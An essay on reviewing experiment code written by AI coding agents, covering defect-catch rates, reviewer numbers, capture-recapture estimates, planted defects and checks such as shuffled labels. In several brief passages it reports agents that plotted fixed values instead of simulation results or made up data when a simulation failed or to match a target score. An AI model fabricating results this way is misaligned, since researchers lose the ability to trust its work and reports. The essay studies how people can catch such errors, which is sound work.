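The researcher wants to know whether to believe one number, or the difference between two, so she can start there and work backwards. She finds the line that prints the number, then the code that computes the metric, the predictions it uses, the model that made them, and the data used to train that model. If the agent's plotting script plots fixed values instead of the simulation's results, as one did in the study by Qiu and colleagues, she will find this within minutes.

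When she works backwards, she meets variables before she knows what they contain, so this method is best as a first pass, in place of the skim suggested earlier. She can then read the data, training and scoring code closely, in the order the program runs it.

| Step | What the researcher does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intention | Before opening the code, she writes down what the number should measure, on which data, and what counts as equal treatment of the two methods. | Inference. Basili and Selby's readers all had a specification, so their experiment did not test its value. |
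| 2. Goal | She tells herself to look for errors that could change which method wins, and to leave names and layout alone. | Experimental for security flaws (Braz and colleagues). Inference for experiment code. |
| 3. Reported number | She finds where the program prints it and checks that the program computed it from this experiment's data. She searches the logs for other runs that the agent left out. | Inference from errors that agents have made. |
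| 4. Metric | She works out the score by hand for a few replies, including an unreadable one, and counts how many questions enter each method's average. | Partly experimental. The tester's role helped pairs at Bosch, but nobody there tested it alone. |
| 5. Predictions | She checks which saved model made them and whether both methods answered the same questions. | Inference. |
| 6. Model | As a supporter of the baseline, she lists the settings that each method actually used and how many it got to try. | Inference. The role is an adaptation of the Bosch method. |
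| 7. Data | She follows the test questions back to the file they came from and checks that no version of them reached training or model selection. | Inference. |
| 8. Close reading | In the three sessions, she writes down what each block computes and compares this with step 1. | Partly experimental. Basili and Selby's readers found more interface faults this way than testers did, but there was no comparison with unguided reading. |
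| 9. Tests | If she intends to rely on the agent's tests, she reads them at the start of a session. | Experimental for finding bugs in the tests (Spadini and colleagues), with no gain for the program itself. |

Tracing the number backwards can miss a step that the agent left out. If the program should have removed duplicate questions and didn't, there is no line of code for her to find. She can catch this only by comparing the code with what she wrote in step 1, so she should write that before the agent's version influences her idea of what the experiment should be.

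## How many reviewers to use, and how to estimate what they missed

Even if the researcher follows all these steps, she will probably miss some defects, so she might ask a colleague to read the agent's code too. Suppose each reader catches a share *p* of the defects, and one reader's misses have nothing to do with the other's. Both then miss a given defect with probability (1 − p)². With *k* such readers, the share that at least one of them catches is

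1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If *p* is 0.5, two readers catch 75 percent of the defects. With an average of two result-changing defects, the chance that none remains is 61 percent, as calculated earlier for a second reading.

Real readers usually do worse than this, because a defect that is hard for one of them tends to be hard for the other. Say that each reader has a probability *q* of catching a particular defect, and that *q* differs between defects. Both miss that defect with probability (1 − q)². Taking the average over all defects gives

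share missed by both = (1 − p)² + variance of *q*

where *p* is now the average of *q*. A variance is never negative, so differences in difficulty can only increase the share that both readers miss. The table compares defects of equal difficulty with the earlier mixture of easy defects (a 90 percent chance of being caught) and hard ones (10 percent).

| Readers | Caught, equal difficulty | No defect remains | Caught, half easy and half hard | No defect remains |
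|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 50% | 37% |
| 2 | 75% | 61% | 59% | 44% |
| 3 | 88% | 78% | 64% | 48% |
| 4 | 94% | 88% | 67% | 52% |

To have a 95 percent chance that no defect remains, she would need six readers if all the defects were equally hard to find, and 29 with the mixture.

She can therefore expect at most the 61 percent from two readers who each catch half of the defects and read in the same way. Two readers with different strengths can catch more, for example if one knows the statistics and the other knows the programming library. This is the argument for giving readers different roles, as the trial at Bosch did.

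*Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which inspections found an average of 57 percent of the defects in code and design documents. Basili and Selby's code readers averaged 54 percent alone. By the formula, two such readers would together find 79 percent if their detections were independent. The comparison is rough, because the material and the ways of counting defects differed, but it suggests that teams find well below the share of defects that the formula predicts.

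### Team size at Lucent

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) tested team size in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, the Lucent experiment mentioned earlier, which covered 88 inspections of one compiler over 18 months. The reviewers came from a pool of 11 experienced developers, with a few others helping at busy times. For each unit of code, about 300 lines on average, the experimenters randomly chose the number of reviewers (one, two or four), whether one team or two separate teams would inspect it, and, if there were two, whether the author would fix the defects the first team found before the second team started. The reviewers prepared alone, without checklists or assigned roles, and then met with the author.

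Pairs found more defects per 1,000 lines than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than pairs. Two people in separate sessions did as well as two in the same session. Repairing the code between sessions didn't reliably help. With two teams of two, it doubled the typical wait from 10 to 20 working days, although only four inspections were done that way. So the researcher and her colleague can review the code separately, both starting from the agent's original version.

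The third and fourth reviewers mostly didn't repeat what the first two had found. The median overlap between reviewers' lists was zero in teams of two and in teams of four. Reviewers in the larger teams also found as many defects each while preparing, so teams of four should have found more than teams of two, but they didn't. Porter and colleagues suggest that the larger teams threw out more of the reported issues in their meetings, possibly including real defects.

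Chance is another possible explanation. Only 13 inspections used a team of four. A simulation run beforehand indicated that five inspections of each kind could reveal a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the catch rate, but the simulated programs averaged at least 53 defects per 1,000 lines. In the real inspections, reviewers found a median of 12 per 1,000 lines, or fewer than four in a typical unit. Unless they missed more than three quarters of the defects, the real code had fewer than the simulated programs, which makes small differences harder to detect. The experiment shows that doubling a team from two to four doesn't guarantee finding more defects, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from a third reader.

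If two independent readers each catch half of the defects, a third of everything they find should be on both lists. When the lists share almost nothing, either each reader caught much less than half or the two were looking for different things. With so few defects per unit, a median overlap of zero is only weak evidence for either explanation.

### People and code mattered more than procedure

The results varied widely even between inspections with the same number of people. A follow-up paper, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), presents a statistical model of the number of defects found in each of the 88 inspections. The percentages below come from the sums of squares reported there.

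| Factor | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| Length of the code | 16% |
| Part of the compiler it belonged to | 12% |
| Whether two particular reviewers took part | 18% |
| Team size, number of sessions and repair, together | 2% |
| Unexplained | 52% |

The comparison is somewhat biased against procedure. The investigators searched through many possible factors, including all 11 reviewers, and kept those that explained the most, but they added team size and the other procedures afterwards regardless of the result. Code length and the part of the compiler the code belonged to may also reflect how many defects there were to find more than how well anyone looked. Still, 18 percent is a lot for two people to account for, and it fits the wide differences between readers in the experiments with known defects.

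The follow-up also weakens the case against single reviewers. One of the two influential reviewers, Reviewer F, never did a one-person inspection. After the model accounted for differences in the code and the reviewers, team size had no significant effect (*p* = 0.61). But only seven inspections used a single reviewer in a single session, because the project dropped that arrangement early as ineffective, so a real benefit from a second reviewer could easily have gone undetected.

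For the researcher, then, who reviews the code may matter more than how many people do. Experience is a poor guide to how well someone reads code, so she would need to measure that skill.

### Whether the readers should meet

Fagan expected the meeting to find most of the errors. Researchers test this by measuring the *meeting gain*, the share of all detected defects that nobody had noted before the meeting. Porter and colleagues found a gain of 30 percent in their own 130 meetings. They cite two earlier figures, about 25 percent from Humphrey and about 5 percent from Votta, who looked at 50 industrial design inspections.

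They offer several explanations for Votta's low figure. His teams were reviewing designs, where a mistake can be more damaging than in code, so they may have prepared more thoroughly. Design teams also tend to be larger, so more people look for defects before the meeting. In either case, the gain depends heavily on preparation. Reviewers who skim the code beforehand leave more for the meeting to find, so a high gain may only mean that they prepared poorly.

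Meetings can also lose defects when a reviewer finds one while preparing but the team never records it. In an earlier experiment with graduate students who inspected requirements documents, Porter and others found gains from meetings about as small as Votta's, and losses that cancelled them out. At Lucent, the meetings dropped about 26 percent of the issues on reviewers' lists. Most were probably false alarms, but the analysis assumed, without checking, that few were real defects, so the net gain may have been less than 30 percent.

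A fair test would compare the meeting with the same number of hours spent on more reading. The Lucent experiment did not make this comparison, because every inspection included a meeting. The researcher can still avoid most of the losses if she and her colleague each finish a written list before they talk, and cross out an item only after checking it against the code. They also need separate lists to estimate how many defects they both missed.

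### Estimating the remainder from the overlap

Suppose the researcher finds six defects, her colleague finds five, and three of them are the same.

| | Colleague found it | Colleague missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Researcher found it** | 3 | 3 |
| **Researcher missed it** | 2 | ? |

The colleague found three of the researcher's six defects, so his catch rate seems to be about 50 percent. If he was equally good at finding the defects she missed, his five defects are half of the total, and the program had ten. Together they have found eight, so about two remain. In general, if one reader finds *n*₁ defects, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* are on both lists, then

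*m* ÷ *n*₁ ≈ *n*₂ ÷ total, so total ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

This method is called *capture-recapture*. Biologists use it to estimate the number of animals in a population they can't see all at once. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many in a second catch have marks. A defect on both lists is like an animal caught twice.

When the numbers are small, the estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If the lists had shared only two defects, the estimated total would be 15, with six still unfound. If they had shared four, it would be 7.5, with half a defect unfound. If they had shared none, the formula would divide by zero. Chapman's version avoids this by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end, which gives (7 × 6 ÷ 4) − 1 = 9.5 for the original example.

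Porter and colleagues tried capture-recapture at Lucent and gave it up, partly because reviewers so often found completely different defects.

### Why the estimate tends to be too low

The method assumes that each defect is equally easy to find and that the readers work independently. If both readers tend to miss the same defects, the estimate will be too low. For example, if the agent's program had ten more defects that neither reader knew enough to recognise, both lists would stay the same and the estimate would still be ten, although the true total would be 20.

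Less extreme differences also cause large errors. In one case that El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated, two readers review a document with 30 defects. Each reader has a 72 percent chance of catching each of the 20 easy defects and an 8 percent chance of catching each of the ten hard ones. On average, each reader finds about 15 defects, and about ten of these are on both lists. Together they find 20, so ten remain. But putting the unrounded averages into the formula gives a total of about 22, or only two remaining. The estimate is too low because both readers mostly find the easy defects, which makes their lists overlap heavily, and the formula gives a lower total when the overlap is larger.

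The estimate can also be too high if one reader concentrates on the data code and the other on the scoring code, because they will find few of the same defects. Giving the researcher and her colleague different roles may therefore help them find more defects but make the estimate of what they missed less reliable.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of the method on documents with known defects. Six to eight software professionals at NASA had read each of eight requirements documents, which contained 15 to 29 defects each. The study combined the readers' lists to form every possible team of two or more, then compared the resulting estimates with the true totals.

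Most of the estimates were too low. The investigators wanted a typical error of no more than 20 percent and no wildly wrong estimates, and no version met that standard with fewer than four readers. The version they came to prefer, the jackknife, allows for some defects being harder to find than others. With three readers, its estimates were typically 27 percent too low. Some other versions had smaller typical errors but were occasionally far off, and with two readers one estimate was about four times the true number.

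These were requirements documents, so the errors may differ for code. Later work doesn't point clearly to a better version. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review, reports that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that there was little experience of using such estimates in practice. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* favours a family of estimators based on "sample coverage". *Evaluation of capture recapture models* (2008) used requirements documents from a student project, containing mistakes the students had really made. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second.

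El-Emam and Laitenberger argue that an inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. Suppose a company wants inspections to find at least 57 percent of defects, and a team has found 20 of 30 defects. An estimated total of 24 is 20 percent too low, but both the estimated share found (83 percent) and the true share (67 percent) are above the target, so the company rightly decides not to inspect again. In their simulations of two readers, Chapman's estimator was the best guide to this decision, and it beat the usual practice of never inspecting again.

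The researcher has a stricter target, because a single remaining defect could overturn her result. Her program also has too few result-changing defects for a reliable estimate. If it has two and both readers find only the easier one, the estimated total is 1 × 1 ÷ 1 = 1, which wrongly implies that none remain. Including every kind of defect would give her larger numbers, but the estimate would then mostly reflect how well the two readers find unclear names and unused variables. A high estimate of remaining defects is a good reason to keep reading, but an estimate near zero shouldn't reassure her much.

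Reviewers' own guesses about the share of defects they found may be just as useful. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors' guesses had a median error of zero, although the professionals in Basili and Selby's study were overconfident.

### Measuring a reader with planted defects

The researcher can measure her own catch rate if her colleague seeds the code with defects. If she finds six out of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 31 to 83 percent by Wilson's method, a standard approximation, and 26 to 88 percent by the more cautious exact method.

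That range is too wide to be very useful. With an average of two result-changing defects, a catch rate of 31 percent gives a 25 percent chance that none remains after her review, while 83 percent gives a 71 percent chance. If she finds 30 of 50 planted errors, the interval narrows to 46 to 72 percent. Fifty errors are too many for one experiment, but she and her colleague could plant a few in each program they review and add up the results over a year. They would need to keep a list of the planted errors so they can remove them all before running the experiment.

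These intervals also depend on the planted errors being as hard to find as real ones. Briand and colleagues report that Musa and others thought planted errors were much easier to find, because natural defects are hard to imitate. Suppose the researcher finds nine out of ten planted reversed comparisons and misspelt variable names, but only 30 percent of the errors that agents really make. Based on the planted errors, she would estimate an 82 percent chance that no result-changing defect remains, when the true chance is 25 percent.

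A better way to choose which defects to plant is to reuse real ones, as the experimenters did with the NASA documents. They put back mistakes that people had made while writing the documents or had discovered later in development. A research group could similarly record the errors it finds in its agents' code, such as a leak between training and test data, and plant similar ones in new programs. But this collection would still leave out the kinds of error that nobody in the group has noticed.

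### When a review finds nothing

If a researcher finds no result-changing defects, how much that should reassure her depends on what she already knew about the code and about how reliably she catches such defects when reading.

In the simple model used so far, with a known average of two such defects and a catch rate of 0.5, the number she finds has an average of *mp* = 1, and the number she misses has an average of *m*(1 − *p*) = 1. For a Poisson distribution, these two numbers are independent. The probability of finding *x* defects and missing *y* is

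e^(−m) × (mp)ˣ × (m(1 − p))ʸ ÷ (x! × y!)

which is the probability of finding *x* multiplied by the probability of missing *y*. Finding none therefore tells her nothing about how many she missed, and she should still expect one.

In practice she doesn't know the average for this program. In the earlier example, it was equally likely to be one (a careful run) or three (a careless run), so an empty review makes a careful run more likely. Bayes' rule gives these expected numbers of missed defects:

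| Defects found | Expected number missed, average known to be 2 | Expected number missed, average either 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.41 |

So an empty review is mildly reassuring if she is unsure how good the code is, but mildly worrying if she is unsure how well she read it. Suppose she knows that such code averages two defects, but she catches 80 percent of defects on a good day and 20 percent on a bad day, and can't tell which kind of day it is. Before she starts, she should expect to miss one defect. If she finds nothing, a bad day becomes more likely, and the expected number missed rises to 1.32.

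Companies that compare each inspection with past results have the same difficulty. They may treat an unusually low defect count as a sign of a poor inspection, but good code could equally explain it. A second reviewer, whether a colleague or an AI, can help distinguish the two if they don't tend to miss the same defects as the first reviewer. Planting errors in the program can also help. If the first reviewer finds no real defects but finds eight of ten errors planted by a colleague, her review was almost certainly not a poor one. The expected number of missed defects then falls to 0.4, provided the planted errors were as hard to find as the real ones.

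## What changes when the author is an AI agent

All the catch rates so far for human readers come from code written by people. A catch rate is an average over the defects in the code, so it can change even if the reader's skill doesn't. Suppose, as before, that a reader catches 90 percent of easy defects and 10 percent of hard ones. If a program averages one of each, her catch rate is 50 percent. If an agent makes as many hard mistakes as a person would but only a quarter as many easy ones, only one defect in five is easy, and her catch rate drops to 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26 percent.

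Even though the reviewer catches a smaller share of the defects, the chance that none remains after review rises slightly, from 37 to 40 percent, because the program starts with fewer. The danger is that she may still assume the old catch rate. On average, she finds about 0.3 defects per program and misses about 0.9. If she still believes that she catches half of them, she will assume that she missed only 0.3.

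### Longer programs

The agent wrote more than three times as many lines as there were in the longest program in Basili and Selby's experiment. Reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the defects in code that long, since both that experiment and the one by Baum and colleagues found signs of this effect in human-written code. Nobody seems to have repeated either comparison with AI-written code, so the only evidence for such code is what developers report.

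In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers who work with coding agents, 55 percent said large changes were difficult to review, and 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and collected 2,590 survey responses there. Sixty percent of those asked said they saw overly large changes more often than before code authors used AI, and 13 percent said less often. Only about 240 to 320 people answered each of the questions comparing review before and after AI, and fewer than one in ten of those invited responded to the survey.

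Agents don't have to produce long changes. The AI-written functions that Improta and colleagues studied were shorter than the human-written ones, so long changes may come mostly from how much people ask for at once. The researcher could ask for the data code first and review it before the agent writes the rest. Each part would then be about as long as the longest programs in the experiments.

### The agent's own mistakes

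An agent's mistakes can involve much more code than the small faults that experimenters usually plant. If that makes them harder to find, reviewers should catch a smaller share of them. This may not hold for every mistake, because made-up data are easy to recognise once a reviewer reaches the line that creates them.

Studies disagree on how far AI bugs differ from human ones. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one that found ten bug patterns in AI-written code that differ from those in human code. Another found that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, made many of the same mistakes as people. Codex also gave some of its code names that suggested the wrong algorithm, an error that a reader who skims would be especially likely to miss. If a function called `split_by_question` actually splits the reworded copies of each question,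 every line that calls it will look correct.

These studies describe the bugs but don't report how often reviewers catch them. The difference between planted and real defects should affect Basili and Selby's figures least, because more than half of the faults they used were the original programmers' own mistakes. But those programmers were human, and nobody seems to have tested the same reviewers on both planted defects and defects that an agent introduced by mistake.

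### An author who can't vouch for the code

A human author can usually explain why a line is there. Bacchelli and Bird estimated that reviewers at Microsoft asked the author in person 20 to 40 percent of the time. Basili and Selby's readers had a specification but no author to question, so their 54 percent catch rate should not fall when this help is missing. In Fagan's inspections and at Lucent, the author took part in the meeting, so those results should be worse without the author, though no experiment has measured by how much.

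The researcher can question the agent at any time, but its answer may not match what the code does or explain why the agent wrote it that way. She has to check each answer against the code, so asking the agent saves her less time than asking a colleague who remembers writing it.

People who submit AI-written changes under their own names can be just as unhelpful. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 24 percent said a change's author could not explain or justify it at least half the time. Forty-nine percent said this happened more often than before, and 26 percent said less often. One interviewee complained of authors who answer, "AI just did this and I left it like that". A reviewer quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code".

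The researcher is the first person to read the agent's program, so no human author has already removed the obvious mistakes. She may therefore have more easy defects to find, which would raise her catch rate but also give her more work. However, developers at the software company did not report a clear increase in problems that the author should have caught.

A reviewer might be tempted to read the agent's explanation instead of its code. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well people find flaws from an explanation alone. They showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight data analyses by a language model, with a description of each method and its results but not the code. They had checked that the descriptions were accurate, warned participants on every task that the AI often makes mistakes, and offered the three best performers a $6 bonus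 on top of $8 in pay.

The participants did not consistently find any of the flaws, and every participant missed some that could have led to bad decisions. They were more likely to notice faulty logic than something missing, and nobody named the variables the model should have added to help predict sales. A second survey described each analysis in clearly separated steps. Eight of nine people then noticed that an analysis meant to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 had tried only one price, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When the description also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed.

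The samples were tiny. The participants had no professional experience in programming or data science, so the researcher should do better than they did. But they had accurate descriptions, and she can't be sure that hers is accurate. An explanation in numbered steps may help her plan her reading, but she still needs to read the code.

### Tidy code

Inconsistent names or a tangled function in human code may mean that the author was confused, so a reviewer can treat them as a warning and slow down. If an agent writes a faulty data split as neatly as a correct one, the reviewer loses this signal, which should lower the catch rate. But tidy code is also easier to follow, which should raise it. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect, although a simple experiment could do so by having reviewers look for the same defects in a tidy and a clumsy version of one program.

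In the study by Cotroneo and colleagues, AI-written code was simpler than human code but had more high-risk security vulnerabilities. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 51 percent of developers found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 40 percent said that they saw subtly incorrect code more often than before, and 26 percent said less often. One interviewee described an AI-written fix to an email product that solved the reported problem but broke mail viewing almost all the time. The team noticed only after adding the change to the product.

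The written description of a change has also become a weaker sign that the author understands the change, because an AI can now write a good description for an author who doesn't. Forty-seven percent of respondents said that descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before, while 20 percent said more often. Yet 42 percent said that they more often spent extra time understanding poorly explained changes, while 25 percent said they did so less often.

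Reviewers also used to decide how closely to read a change based on the author's track record. One interviewee now reads every change as if an intern had written it. The researcher should do the same, because an agent that wrote a sound program last week may have misunderstood today's request.

### What reviewers do when they think an AI wrote the code

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier eye-tracking studies of where people look when they believe a machine wrote the code. In 2020, Bertram and others found that reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when told that a patch was machine-generated. In 2024, Tang and others studied programmers checking and repairing code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Those who knew where the code came from searched more and moved their eyes more often between the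 code and the comments.

Khojah and colleagues ran an experiment with 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each participant had up to ten minutes to review each of four Python files, which averaged 77 lines. People had written all the code, but comments in two files labelled certain passages as generated by a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried this label for some participants but not others, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

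Participants spent longer looking at the labelled passages. The difference reached about 15 seconds, or 60 percent, on a 25-line passage, and was negligible on passages that were quick to read. The main estimate from the team's statistical model works out at about 39 percent more time, with a 95 percent interval of 9 to 75 percent.

The team also measured how far reviewers' eyes jumped between resting points, because people who read in detail tend to make shorter jumps. The jumps were no shorter on labelled code, so by this measure reviewers did not review it more thoroughly, although many said they had.

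The experiment doesn't show whether the extra time helped participants find defects. The files contained planted faults, but the team didn't count how many each person noticed, and it told participants that it would not assess their performance. The length of eye jumps is also an indirect measure, since someone can move their eyes in small steps and still misunderstand the code. An earlier study gives some reason to expect a benefit from looking longer, because people who looked at faulty code for longer also found more bugs.

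The label may have affected participants in other ways. It highlighted the passage and quoted the prompt that had supposedly produced it, and 14 participants said they used the prompt. Some went back and forth between the prompt and the code, so they may have spent longer because they were comparing the two, regardless of who they thought had written the code. The researcher can get the same help by keeping her instructions to the agent beside the program while she reads it. Even a short prompt can show that the agent did something she never asked for.

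Twelve of the 32 participants changed what they looked for in labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected the logic to be sound and concentrated on style and readability, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. In experiment code, concentrating on style and readability would leave the defects that change results for last.

In a larger experiment, telling reviewers that the author had used AI did not detectably change their ratings of the code or its author, or the number of comments they left. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. A sentence in each description said whether the author had used AI. Some engineers may not have noticed it, and nearly all of them used AI to write code themselves, so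 the result may not apply to people who rarely do. The same code did get lower ratings when its author was described as a junior engineer.

The paper doesn't report how many of the planted bugs the engineers found. Some engineers left no comments even on code that contained bugs, and partway through the study the experimenters began to require at least one comment. So neither experiment gives the researcher a reason to adjust her catch rate just because she knows an AI wrote the code.

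### How researchers check AI-written code

A catch rate for reading applies only if somebody reads the code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) is based on 527 accounts collected in summer 2025 from researchers, mostly at American universities. Each researcher described one recent task they had used AI for and how they decided that the output was acceptable. The percentages below are shares of the 506 accounts that were clear enough to classify, and one account can mention several methods of checking.

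| How the respondent judged the output | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Had another person check it | 2.0% |

The most common check on this list does not catch silent errors. Respondents may have read the code more often than their accounts suggest, because they wrote only what came to mind. But one admitted that "the more complicated it gets, the less I read it", and another often ran code before reviewing it.

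Respondents' confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to how they had checked, and it had almost no correlation with the number of methods they reported (0.05). It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and in their ability to do the task without it (0.30). People who trust the tool may therefore feel that they have checked its work well even when they have checked little. The survey didn't record whether the code was correct, so it couldn't test whether the confident respondents were right.

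People reported similar methods regardless of their programming experience. But those with less than about four years of experience tended to have more confidence in the tool than in themselves, while those with more experience tended to have more confidence in themselves.

Most of these respondents used ChatGPT, and only seven named the coding agent Claude Code as their main tool. Many of the tasks were small, such as joining two tables or changing the colours in a chart. An agent that writes an entire experiment produces much more code to read, so the share of researchers who read it could well be lower.

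### More attention to design, less to each line

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71 percent of professional reviewers agreed that their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed the shift because AI tools now handled minor problems. Others seemed to have little choice, including one who had lost the patience to read line by line. Forty-seven percent of respondents said that they now more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted in their reviews, while 19 percent said that this happened less often.

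With this shift, reviewers should catch a larger share of design errors and a smaller share of single-line errors, though the survey measured neither. The researcher needs to find both kinds. The graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, but in the invented scoring loop that skips unreadable replies, one `continue` statement puts the worse method ahead. A reviewer who looked only at the overall design would see a program that calculates accuracy and miss the error.

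Leaving the details to an AI tool is safe only if the tool finds the errors that matter. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews drew the developers' attention to particular places, which led them to find more minor issues but no more of the serious ones. The developers also took as long as before and were no more confident. An AI's comments can therefore make a review look more productive without helping the reviewer find more of the defects that could change a result.

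*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that on public GitHub projects, agents' pull requests received fewer reviews and less discussion than people's, and developers merged them several times faster. It also warns that such trends are unstable. Agents may get simpler tasks, so faster approval doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers were careless.

### The closest measurements of detection

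No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure what share of defects programmers catch in experiment code written by an AI. The nearest result, from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), concerns general programming. Paid reviewers spent a median of 50 minutes looking for bugs that other people had inserted into AI-written code, but language models trained or prompted to criticise code caught many more of the bugs than the reviewers did.

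The paper attributes the reviewers' poor results mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the tasks. It also says they were not the best reviewers available. The code in the experiment was AI-written, but people had planted the bugs. The experiment therefore suggests that paying someone to read AI-written code for most of an hour doesn't guarantee a high catch rate, but it doesn't show how many of an agent's own errors the researcher would find.

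Results like this encourage people who want to drop human review. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that coding agents are now capable enough to make it unnecessary for software quality. Even if that is true of products, whose users will report many of the faults that slip through, it wouldn't show that a researcher can trust an experimental result that nobody else will check.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) used one company's records to test indirectly whether reviewers miss more defects in AI-written changes. If they do, bug fixes should follow those changes more often. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after a change labelled as AI-written than in the week after one of their other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests that they were simply busier. The difference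 between the two increases was close to zero (*p* = 0.78).

The paper calls this result suggestive, because the analysis couldn't determine whether a fix concerned the earlier change. Like any count of later fixes, the comparison also leaves out defects that nobody notices.

The missing experiment could be fairly small. Investigators could take programs that agents wrote to reproduce published results, have specialists compare the programs with the original code to list the errors, and then ask new readers to find those errors. If each reader's attempt to find each defect were independent, about 55 attempts per condition would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 54 and 28 percent. Some readers are better at finding defects than others, so the attempts would not be independent and the study would need more of them. Compiling a complete list of the agents'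 errors would probably be the hardest part.

### Which results carry over

Findings about how people read code should apply to agent-written code better than the catch rates do, because an AI author changes the code and its defects but not the reader's memory or attention. The judgements below are inferences from the conditions of each study.

| Result for human-written code | Does it carry over? |
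|---|---|
| Single readers found 54% of faults (Basili and Selby) | Probably too high for a long program with silent errors. Their 28% for the database program is a safer guide. |
| Inspections found 82% of known errors at Aetna (Fagan) | No. They covered the design as well as the code, and the team could question the programmer. |
| Readers differ widely in how much they find | Yes, but the best readers may be different people if the errors require knowledge of machine learning. |
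| Reviewers found one defect more often in the first file than in the last (Fregnan and colleagues) | Probably. Attention can fade whoever wrote the code. |
| Telling reviewers what to look for helps (Braz and colleagues) | Probably, if the instruction names errors that agents make. |
| Two readers miss many of the same defects | Yes. With one easy defect in five, a second reader raises the share caught only from 26 to 35 percent. |

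These catch rates don't apply to code that a human or AI wrote to mislead readers, because the author can choose the errors that readers are most likely to miss.

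## What tests, repeated runs and AI reviewers add to human reading

The researcher can also run the agent's program. When she can predict the result of a run, she can judge the program by its output without following every line. Basili and Selby found that running a program exposes different faults from reading it, which is a good reason to do both. She can also give the code to an *AI reviewer*, a language model that reads a change and comments on it.

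### Runs with a predictable result

The agent's table has no known right answer, but the researcher can make a smaller test set that has one. She could write 1,000 replies, 600 correct, 200 wrong and 200 unreadable, and run the agent's scoring code on them. The code should report 60 percent, but the invented loop that skips unreadable replies would report 75 percent. This check covers only the situations she thinks of, so if she included no unreadable replies, the faulty loop would give the right answer and she would miss the error.

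She can also run the old method on both sides of the comparison, where any gap should be small enough to come from chance. In the sketch with unfair tuning, one side would get four learning rates and the other only one, so the side with four would probably win by a clear margin. This check can't expose an error that applies to both sides alike, such as leaked test data, even if the leak helps one method more in the real experiment.

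A published score can also help reveal errors. If the paper that introduced the old method reports 66 percent on a public test set and the agent's version scores 58, something is probably wrong with the data, the scoring or the settings. The researcher should leave the published score out of her instructions, because an agent that knows the target could make up data to match it. Some of the agents that Qiu and colleagues tested made up data when a simulation failed. Even a genuine match is no evidence that the code for the new method is right.

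Rerunning an experiment with new seeds exposes a result that the agent picked from many runs. In the earlier best-of-20 example, scores vary with the seed by a standard deviation of one point. If the researcher averages five runs of each method with new seeds, and the methods are equally good, their averages will be within about 1.2 points of each other 95 percent of the time. But new seeds don't reveal an error that recurs in every run. Twenty runs of a program with a leak may agree closely, which makes the wrong result look more reliable.

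### Shuffled labels, worked through

The shuffled-label check tests for leaks. A label is the correct answer stored with a question. Once the labels are shuffled, a question's text gives no information about its label, so training can't help a model with questions it hasn't seen, and its accuracy on them should fall to the level of guessing.

Suppose the agent's 2,000 questions each have four options, with the right answers spread evenly among them. The researcher saves a backup of the data file and then runs this:

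```python
questions = load_examples("questions.jsonl")
labels = [q.label for q in questions]
random.shuffle(labels)
for q, label in zip(questions, labels):
    q.label = label
save_examples(questions, "questions.jsonl")
```

She then runs the agent's whole program unchanged. If the program is sound, both methods should score about 25 percent. If it splits the data correctly, the test set contains 400 questions in five wordings each. A model that gives the same answer to all five wordings of a question makes only 400 independent guesses, so 95 percent of runs of a sound program should score between 21 and 29 percent.

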